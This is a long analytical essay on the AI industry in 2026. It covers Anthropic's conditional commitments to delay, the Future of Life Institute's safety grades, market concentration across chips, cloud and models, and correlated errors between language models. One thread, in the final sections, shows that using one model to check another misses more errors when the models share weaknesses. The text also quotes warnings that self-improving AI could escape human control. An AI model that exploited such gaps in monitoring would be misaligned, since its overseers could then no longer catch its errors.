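Anthropic's new commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

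The first two promises resemble the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but neither requires Anthropic to delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A single careless competitor releases it from the second promise. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, which is hard to establish when rival models are close in capability and companies keep their best ones private.

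Anthropic gained flexibility but also took on more disclosure. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review of some reports. It must also commission a check roughly once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. These measures make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop. The terms are also not settled, as Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026.

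### The AI Safety Index

Individual cases can mislead, because journalists and critics notice retreats more readily than routine compliance. The broadest comparison is the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

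| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
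| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

Grades fell for four of the eight companies graded in both editions and rose for one, but small changes mean little. OpenAI's score, for example, is 0.02 short of a C+. The institute also added two indicators after the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

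The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds, and that some now make their restraint conditional on what competitors do. The shift at all four companies is better evidence of a common pressure than any one company's explanation. Competition is an obvious candidate, but the companies also faced the same hostile politics and immature tests.

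The three top-scoring companies also build the most capable models, and the failing grades went to companies with less capable ones, so the ranking doesn't support the simple view that the companies racing hardest are the least careful. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this pattern when each team knows only its own capability, but it could equally arise because large companies can afford more evaluators and face more scrutiny from journalists and legislators.

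The grades also depend heavily on disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company that does little from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The panel had no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are prominent in warning about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral, a French open-weight developer, objecting that the method penalises companies whose customers add their own safety controls. A stricter or more lenient panel would probably lower or raise every grade, but Mistral's complaint is more serious because, if correct, it would affect how the companies rank against each other.

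None of the 37 indicators measures what share of a company's budget or staff goes to safety. On staffing, the institute reports only that it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also says it could not assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This gap is serious because the race models predict how companies divide their resources. If a developer doubled its safety staff while its capability research grew tenfold, safety's share would fall even as its published policies looked better each year.

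### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but thinks a company can start a race in the opposite direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public accounts of risk should help society oversee the industry.

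In Askell and colleagues' terms, this changes the payoffs, because a careful company gains staff or sales and so loses less by being careful alone. The mechanism is plausible because a few hundred skilled researchers can matter greatly to an AI company, and they understand safety practices far better than most customers do. But the evidence is the testimony of one executive with an interest in the conclusion, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them.

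Amodei also concedes that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Mowshowitz doubts the case for Anthropic's race to the top. He replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so encourages its rivals to do both. Anyone who considers even Anthropic's precautions inadequate should think the harm outweighs the benefit. He also points out that Amodei himself says the strategy works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever practice it is known for, which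 may give rivals a false impression of what recruits value.

The disagreement depends on how much a strong competitor raises everyone's pace and how much influence over safety Anthropic would lose by coming second. Nobody has measured either. Amodei's argument holds only if the loss of influence is large. If most of that influence comes from publishing methods and recruiting well, a company slightly behind could have it while putting less pressure on the leader.

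A reputation for safety can also hurt a company commercially. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that its safety stance could bring "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that the harm is large, but it does suggest that the rewards of being careful vary with politics.

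### Practices that spread

Some safety practices have spread between companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. It also says that some companies now block help with biological weapons using classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. GovAI credits such frameworks with laying the groundwork for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once a voluntary practice becomes law, it also applies to companies that would not have adopted it to attract recruits or customers.

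Imitation is only part of the explanation. At a government summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write frameworks of this kind. Five companies published fuller versions before the Future of Life Institute's latest edition, and the institute links those versions to approaching legal deadlines in the US and Europe. It also notes that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Public pressure and law could have produced much the same documents without any race to the top, although Anthropic's early example probably gave legislators something to work from.

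The measures that spread were also comparatively easy to adopt. A framework takes some staff time, and Anthropic says it was able to implement its ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost. A company that kept a promise to pause could lose its market position, and the four companies that had made such a promise have weakened it. Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's better safeguard has the same limit, since it applies only where the cost is comparable or lower. The race to the top seems to work for precautions that a company can adopt alone without much expense or risk to its market position, but not for those that most need rivals to act together.

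Companies can also copy each other in loosening restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and that all gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Contracts gave them an obvious reason to compete, but governments were also asking for the technology, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether rivalry or demand drove the change. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result, which is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides a company's restrictions.

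### "Not a safe AI company"

The most public challenge to the race to the top came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. It calls on readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

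The signatories include safety researchers, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They all distrust Anthropic but don't agree on what a safe company would do. The statement doesn't rank Anthropic below its competitors. Its preamble says they are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, could therefore sign it without contradicting the institute's index, which ranks Anthropic first with a C+.

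*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on the statement, describes the Center's three main charges. One is that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) supports this. He summarises the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei's November essay calls for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with the prospectus, because Anthropic wants a rule that binds everyone and intends to compete until there is one.

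The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, is true. But the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new text, a changelog and a long explanation.

The third claim, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, is more contested. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, than the one that passed. But Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, Amodei says federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can add to.

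Amodei had answered much of this a month before the statement, when the safety advocate Nathan Calvin made similar complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei defended the February changes as necessary for flexibility and agreed that the company could have handled some other matters better, including the draft bill and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He argued that the company's costly choices outweighed these mistakes, citing strict filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of the Mythos model, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

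Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, but thinks that other considerations left it little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public can't see. Still, a company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its policies. These show that a leading developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety without waiting for its rivals. However, the loss from refusing a customer or delaying one model is limited, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it ever faced the open-ended loss a pause would bring.

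## How concentrated AI development is, and why

How much a developer would lose by pausing depends partly on how many rivals could take its customers. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, and many others train models, but nearly all of them depend on a much smaller number of companies that make chips and run data centres.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every company in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same score.

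Cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in data centres, makes a convenient example because Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, publishes shares every quarter. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives its figures for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Alibaba and Oracle 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. These nine companies contribute

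26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 1,346.

Another twelve companies with about 1% each add 12 points, and the rest add very little. The index is therefore about 1,360, equivalent to a market of seven to eight equal-sized companies.

When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*² in the sum, so the index rises by 2*ab*. In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption.

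A merger of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses would add 2 × 26 × 19 = 988 points and raise the index to about 2,350, well over the limit. A merger of Microsoft and Oracle would add 152 points, but the index would reach only about 1,510 and their joint share would be 23%, so neither presumption would apply. A merger of Google and Anthropic would add 64 points, although it would unite two of the strongest AI developers. An agency worried about AI models would have to measure shares of a different market.

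The thresholds also apply only to mergers, so a cloud company that grew from 26% to 50% of the market by winning customers could raise the index more than most mergers do without triggering them.

### Chips

The most concentrated part of the supply chain is the making of chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for several stages, mostly from 2025 market data:

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Index |
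|---|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Largest of three companies, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, at about 86%. That share alone would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,400. Such estimates depend on how analysts treat Google and Amazon, which design accelerators largely for their own data centres. A chip that Google makes for itself has no sale price, so market shares based on sales can understate how much computing power comes from Nvidia's competitors.

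Nvidia relies on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture its chips. The dominant foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those three shares produce a concentration index of at least 5,320. The shares cover all chips, including those in phones and cars, so they understate AI's dependence on Taiwan. For the most advanced processors, Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of manufacturing at 92%.

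A dominant supplier can raise its price or stop supplying. Akimitsu shows that how much a price rise matters depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 0.1%, but nobody can make the chip without it. Gallium is such an input. China produces about 99% of primary gallium, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Both threats are serious for accelerators, because accelerators make up a large part of a data centre's cost.

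### Computing power

Synergy's cloud shares measure business spending on rented infrastructure, which came to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for websites, databases and other work unrelated to AI. The figure also leaves out computers that Google and Meta use themselves.

Measured by cloud market share, concentration has recently fallen a little. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61% in late 2023 and 63% in late 2025. A year later it was back at 61%. The sum of the squares of their three shares fell from 1,410 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1,293 a year later, though rounding in the published shares may account for some of the difference.

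Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, has become more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, it converts each type into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on theoretical performance.

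The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
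| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, so no developer was far ahead of the other four. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so most AI computing power was not used to train or run these five developers' models. A newcomer could in principle rent some of it, but mostly from companies that already supply or own the leading developers.

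### Models and their users

How concentrated the market for models is depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of usage and no other had as much as 16%, which gives an index of about 1,150. A merger between the largest provider and a rival with 15% would add 570 points, leaving the index below 1,800. But the merged company would have 34% of the market, enough to trigger the other presumption.

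OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy from a developer or a cloud company. Its customers have chosen a service that makes comparing prices easy. In July, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity there, and American developers had 33%. But American developers would collect about 85% of the revenue if every Chinese token cost as much as GLM-5.2's output and every American token cost as much as Claude Fable 5's.

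Development looks even less concentrated when measured by the number of models each company releases, with an index of about 490 in 2025. But this measure gives an obscure model as much weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. A similar count by country shows that most models come from China and the United States. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American ones released 68.

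Distribution to ordinary users is the hardest layer to measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around one billion users worldwide in September 2026, and Epoch AI (2025) counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. Neither number is a market share, because one person can use several assistants, and an assistant built into a search engine or office program reaches people who never chose it. This gives Google and Microsoft an advantage that model rankings don't measure.

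Developers also sell through the cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, for which Anthropic paid them $360 million. Anthropic therefore made most of its sales without cloud partners, though it did most of its computing through them.

### Fixed costs and scale

The main economic reason for concentration is that training a model costs the same whether one person uses it or a billion do. If training costs *F* and each unit of use costs *c* to serve, the average cost per unit for *q* units is *F*/*q* + *c*. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. To break even, a company that sells a billion units of a million tokens must charge $12 per unit, while one that sells ten billion must charge only $3.

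The same arithmetic limits how many companies can survive. Suppose customers buy *Q* units in total at a price *p*. If *n* equal companies share the market, each earns (*p* − *c*)*Q*/*n* towards its training costs *F*, so *n* cannot stay above (*p* − *c*)*Q*/*F* for long. With ten billion units sold at $6, the total margin is $40 billion, which supports four companies if each spends $10 billion on training. If sales double but training costs triple to $30 billion, the margin of $80 billion supports only two. A fast-growing market can therefore become more concentrated if training costs grow faster than sales.

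Companies have had good reason to increase training spending quickly, because models improve predictably with more computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, puts growth in the effective computing power used for training at tenfold a year, including gains from both better algorithms and more hardware. Akimitsu cites a doubling of training compute every six months, or fourfold growth a year, though cheaper chips offset part of the cost.

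*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies economies of scope as well as scale. A company can adapt one general model to write software, answer customers' questions or summarise medical papers, and every new use helps pay for the same training run. A specialist that trains a model for one industry has to recover the cost from that industry's customers alone.

They also describe competition so strong in 2024 that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call the extreme case Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. In the invented example that price is $2, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Only companies with another source of money can stay in such a market, so a price war that looks like healthy competition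 may be reducing the number of future competitors. The pressure may have eased since then, as Epoch AI's calculations for 2025 assume that Anthropic earns a gross margin of between 40% and 80% on running its models.

### Other advantages of leading companies

Computing power is scarce as well as expensive. A new US power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. A company that secured electricity and chips early has capacity that a richer latecomer can't quickly buy. This capacity is valuable enough that Anthropic and Google now rent data-centre capacity from xAI's parent.

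User data may also strengthen a lead. A developer can learn from people's conversations with its model what they want and where the model fails, then use this to improve the next version, which attracts more people. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip, meaning that a modest lead would reinforce itself until one company dominated. But in 2024 xAI reached the top three on a leading public ranking only 17 months after its founding, without years of its own users' conversations. It did benefit from close ties to X, Musk's social network, and few newcomers have anything similar.

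Skilled researchers are another scarce input, and companies with the most computing power can offer them the most interesting experiments. But researchers can leave, and the concentration of talent at OpenAI helped to create a competitor when former employees founded Anthropic.

The most important advantage could come from AI that speeds up its developer's own research. Suppose each month of lead makes the leader's research 5% faster. A three-month lead would then grow by 0.15 months each month. If rivals also close 10% of the gap each month by studying released models and hiring the leader's staff, they recover 0.3 months, so the lead shrinks. The lead grows only if faster research adds more to it than rivals recover. Open models trail closed ones by about three months, which doesn't suggest that any developer has a runaway lead, but such a lead would appear first in models that companies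 keep for their own use.

### Investments and cloud contracts

Few independent developers could have paid for all this alone. OpenAI and Anthropic instead took investment from cloud companies and rented computers from them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three of these arrangements using public and confidential documents. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

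In return, the cloud companies received large shareholdings in the developers and some rights to revenue. Depending on the deal, they also gained exclusive or preferential treatment, a right to be consulted, or potential influence through board seats. Some deals let the partners place engineers in each other's offices and design chips together. The partnerships did not rule out the cloud companies eventually buying the developers outright.

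The contracts also required the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back in orders for computing that costs it $1.5 billion to supply. Its net outlay is $2.5 billion, although it owns shares for which it paid $4 billion. FTC staff call this circular spending and suggest that it may limit the investor's potential losses. The developer also can't spend most of the money elsewhere, so a large investment gives it less freedom than the total amount would suggest.

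FTC staff identify several ways the partnerships could weaken competition. A cloud company might favour its partner when computing power is short. Exclusivity terms and technical work specific to one company's chips can make it hard for the developer to leave. Each cloud company also builds its own AI models, and may learn about its partner's methods, finances and customers in ways that help it compete. The study covered only three partnerships, with confidential evidence up to September 2024. Staff described plausible risks but did not establish that harm had occurred or assess whether anyone had broken the law.

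Since then, developers have spread their business among more suppliers but still depend on them. By 2026 OpenAI was renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, which had relied mostly on Amazon and Google, added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Both still owned almost none of the computers they used. After a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving its 20% share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud. This loosened one financial tie but left Microsoft with more of the income from selling OpenAI's technology.

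Amazon also depends on Anthropic, which is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that one Indiana campus held about 700,000 of those chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Losing Anthropic would be costly for Amazon, and Anthropic could not easily leave because it has fitted so much of its work to Amazon's hardware. This is closer to mutual dependence than to control, though Amazon has many other customers and Anthropic has few other places to find that many chips.

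### The scale of capital

Computing costs have outgrown the investments that the FTC studied. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI's spending rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly twice the $24.3 billion total of the investments in the FTC report.

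Developers can raise sums like these by selling shares to the public, and Anthropic filed a prospectus to do so in 2026. Public investors, unlike Amazon and Google, don't sell computing power to a developer or build competing models, so their money would make the developer less financially dependent on its cloud partners. Much of that money would probably still go to the owners of data centres, so selling shares would do less to reduce concentration in computing.

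Newcomers would also struggle to match this spending, because hardly any company could raise that much without already having customers, a well-known model and access to chips.

### Pressures against concentration

These advantages have not yet given any developer a secure lead. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

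The leaders were also very close in quality. Korinek and Vipra use a ranking in which people compare two models' answers, with no fixed set of questions, and each model gains or loses points based on the results. A model that leads another by Δ points should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55.3% chance of winning. Google and Anthropic had each held first place earlier that year. In late 2026, the leader still depends on whether a test measures capability or consistency.

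Prices fell as the gaps narrowed. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in less than 20 months. Even customers who never changed supplier gained, because the possibility that they might switch was enough to force the price down.

Many customers can switch models easily. A business that sends requests through a service such as OpenRouter can try another model with little effort, and an individual can open a different chat assistant for free. Switching becomes harder once a company has tested its software against one model's behavior or given an agent access to its records. AI developers face much higher costs when they change cloud suppliers. Model developers can therefore compete intensely even when there is little competition among the companies that supply their computing power.

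Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, since customers can switch to a free model that is only a few months behind. They also spare other companies the cost of training a model from scratch. But anyone who runs an open-weight model still needs chips, and usually rents them from a large cloud company. Open weights therefore reduce concentration among developers but do almost nothing to reduce it among chipmakers and cloud companies.

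Companies may also stop releasing open models, because publishing weights is partly a strategy for companies that are behind. Meta started with a weaker model than its rivals and earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving the model away. Korinek and Vipra think openness was its only way to matter in the market at the time. Open models will probably keep coming as long as several well-funded followers want to weaken the leaders, but any follower that catches up will have more to gain from charging for its models.

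## How dependence on a few models spreads failures

Concentration affects how AI systems fail as well as what they cost. If a thousand businesses each used a different model on different computers, most of their failures would come at different times. AI failures can become correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together, in three ways. Many services may use the same model, so one flaw or outage affects all of them. Models from different developers may make the same mistakes, because the developers trained them on similar data in similar ways. Rival developers may rent from the same cloud company or depend on the same software, so one fault can stop several of them at once.

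Outages and shared errors need different defences. A business that buys from two developers can keep working when one has an outage, but the second model doesn't help if both give the same wrong answer.

### When one model checks another

Companies increasingly use one model to review another's work. Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases and a second model checks every answer. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all cases contain an undetected error. If the two models share weaknesses that make the checker miss half of the errors, the figure rises to 5%.

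Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases, and a company can check its answers with either of two other models, each of which also errs in 10% of cases. The first checker's errors are independent of the original model's, while half of the second checker's errors fall on cases the original model also gets wrong. Ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish the two checkers, because they measure each one alone. If the company multiplied the error rates, it would estimate a 1% risk of both models failing with either checker, but the actual risk with the second is 5%. The second checker is still worth having, since it halves the number of errors that go undetected.

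Combining forecasts from copies of one model adds especially little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same large language model (LLM) forecast the answers to 50 questions. *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The measured correlation was about 0.68, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

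### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants, and the usual worry is a similar rare shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

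In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the many others are equally ordinary. The recruiters at the two firms each independently rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time and second another 10%.

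If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first gets the outstanding applicant 60% of the time. The other firm has a 60% chance in the remaining 40% of cases, or 24% overall. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has a 42% chance. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 49% and its rival's falls to 39%. The rival then does slightly better by switching too, which leaves each firm with a 40% chance, down from 42%, even though both now use the more accurate tool. Both firms then overlook any applicant the algorithm overlooks, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed them.

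Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice must still be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks applicants less accurately. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better if both used recruiters. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

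The trap exists only when the algorithm is modestly better. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, one of the two firms would hire that person in 90% of cases, compared with 84% for two recruiters. The losses in the published examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's payoff is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. Losses can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person's work is worth. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there.

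The argument also depends on the firms competing for the same people. It could apply to banks choosing borrowers or investors choosing start-ups. Two hospitals that use the same model to read scans avoid this loss, because a correct reading at one doesn't prevent a correct reading at the other, though both will miss whatever the model fails to detect.

### Different models with the same mistakes

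Using models from several developers would solve much of this problem if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested whether they do, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

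When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The models' résumé ratings also had correlated errors when measured against human ratings.

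Several traits predicted which models would make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. Even after accounting for these traits, more accurate models had more of their wrong answers in common. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared their wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models.

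Part of that last result may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models are more likely to choose them. An error in the answer key would have the same effect, since two good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

The study also shows that a model acting as a judge tends to approve wrong answers it would also have given, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own developer. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a varied set of language models, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

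In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from five developers. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Newer studies also find strong correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families, voting on language-reasoning questions, were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Going beyond five judges added almost nothing, because the formula for effective forecasters can never give more than 1/ρ. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, a hundred judges are worth less than 2.5 independent ones.

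*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as causes. But its measure exaggerates the problem, because it subtracts the outcome from each forecast and the outcome is the same for every model. Two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both answer 50%, and their errors would match exactly even though neither has a weakness.

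Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a similar objection to the leaderboard results. Even unrelated models tend to fail the same hard questions. When they adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on the same two leaderboards shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

But the adjustment can hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a type of statistical model, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When compared only with one another, the forests appeared unrelated despite their common design, because the method attributed their shared failures to hard questions. The similarity emerged only after the researchers added other types of model. If today's language models all have the same blind spot, the adjustment could likewise count it as difficulty, and Jo and colleagues can't yet tell whether this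 is happening.

Whichever explanation is right, someone who relies on a checker faces the same number of missed errors, but the best remedy differs. If similar training causes the shared mistakes, a checker trained differently should catch more of them. If the cases are just hard, the checker has to be stronger or have more information.

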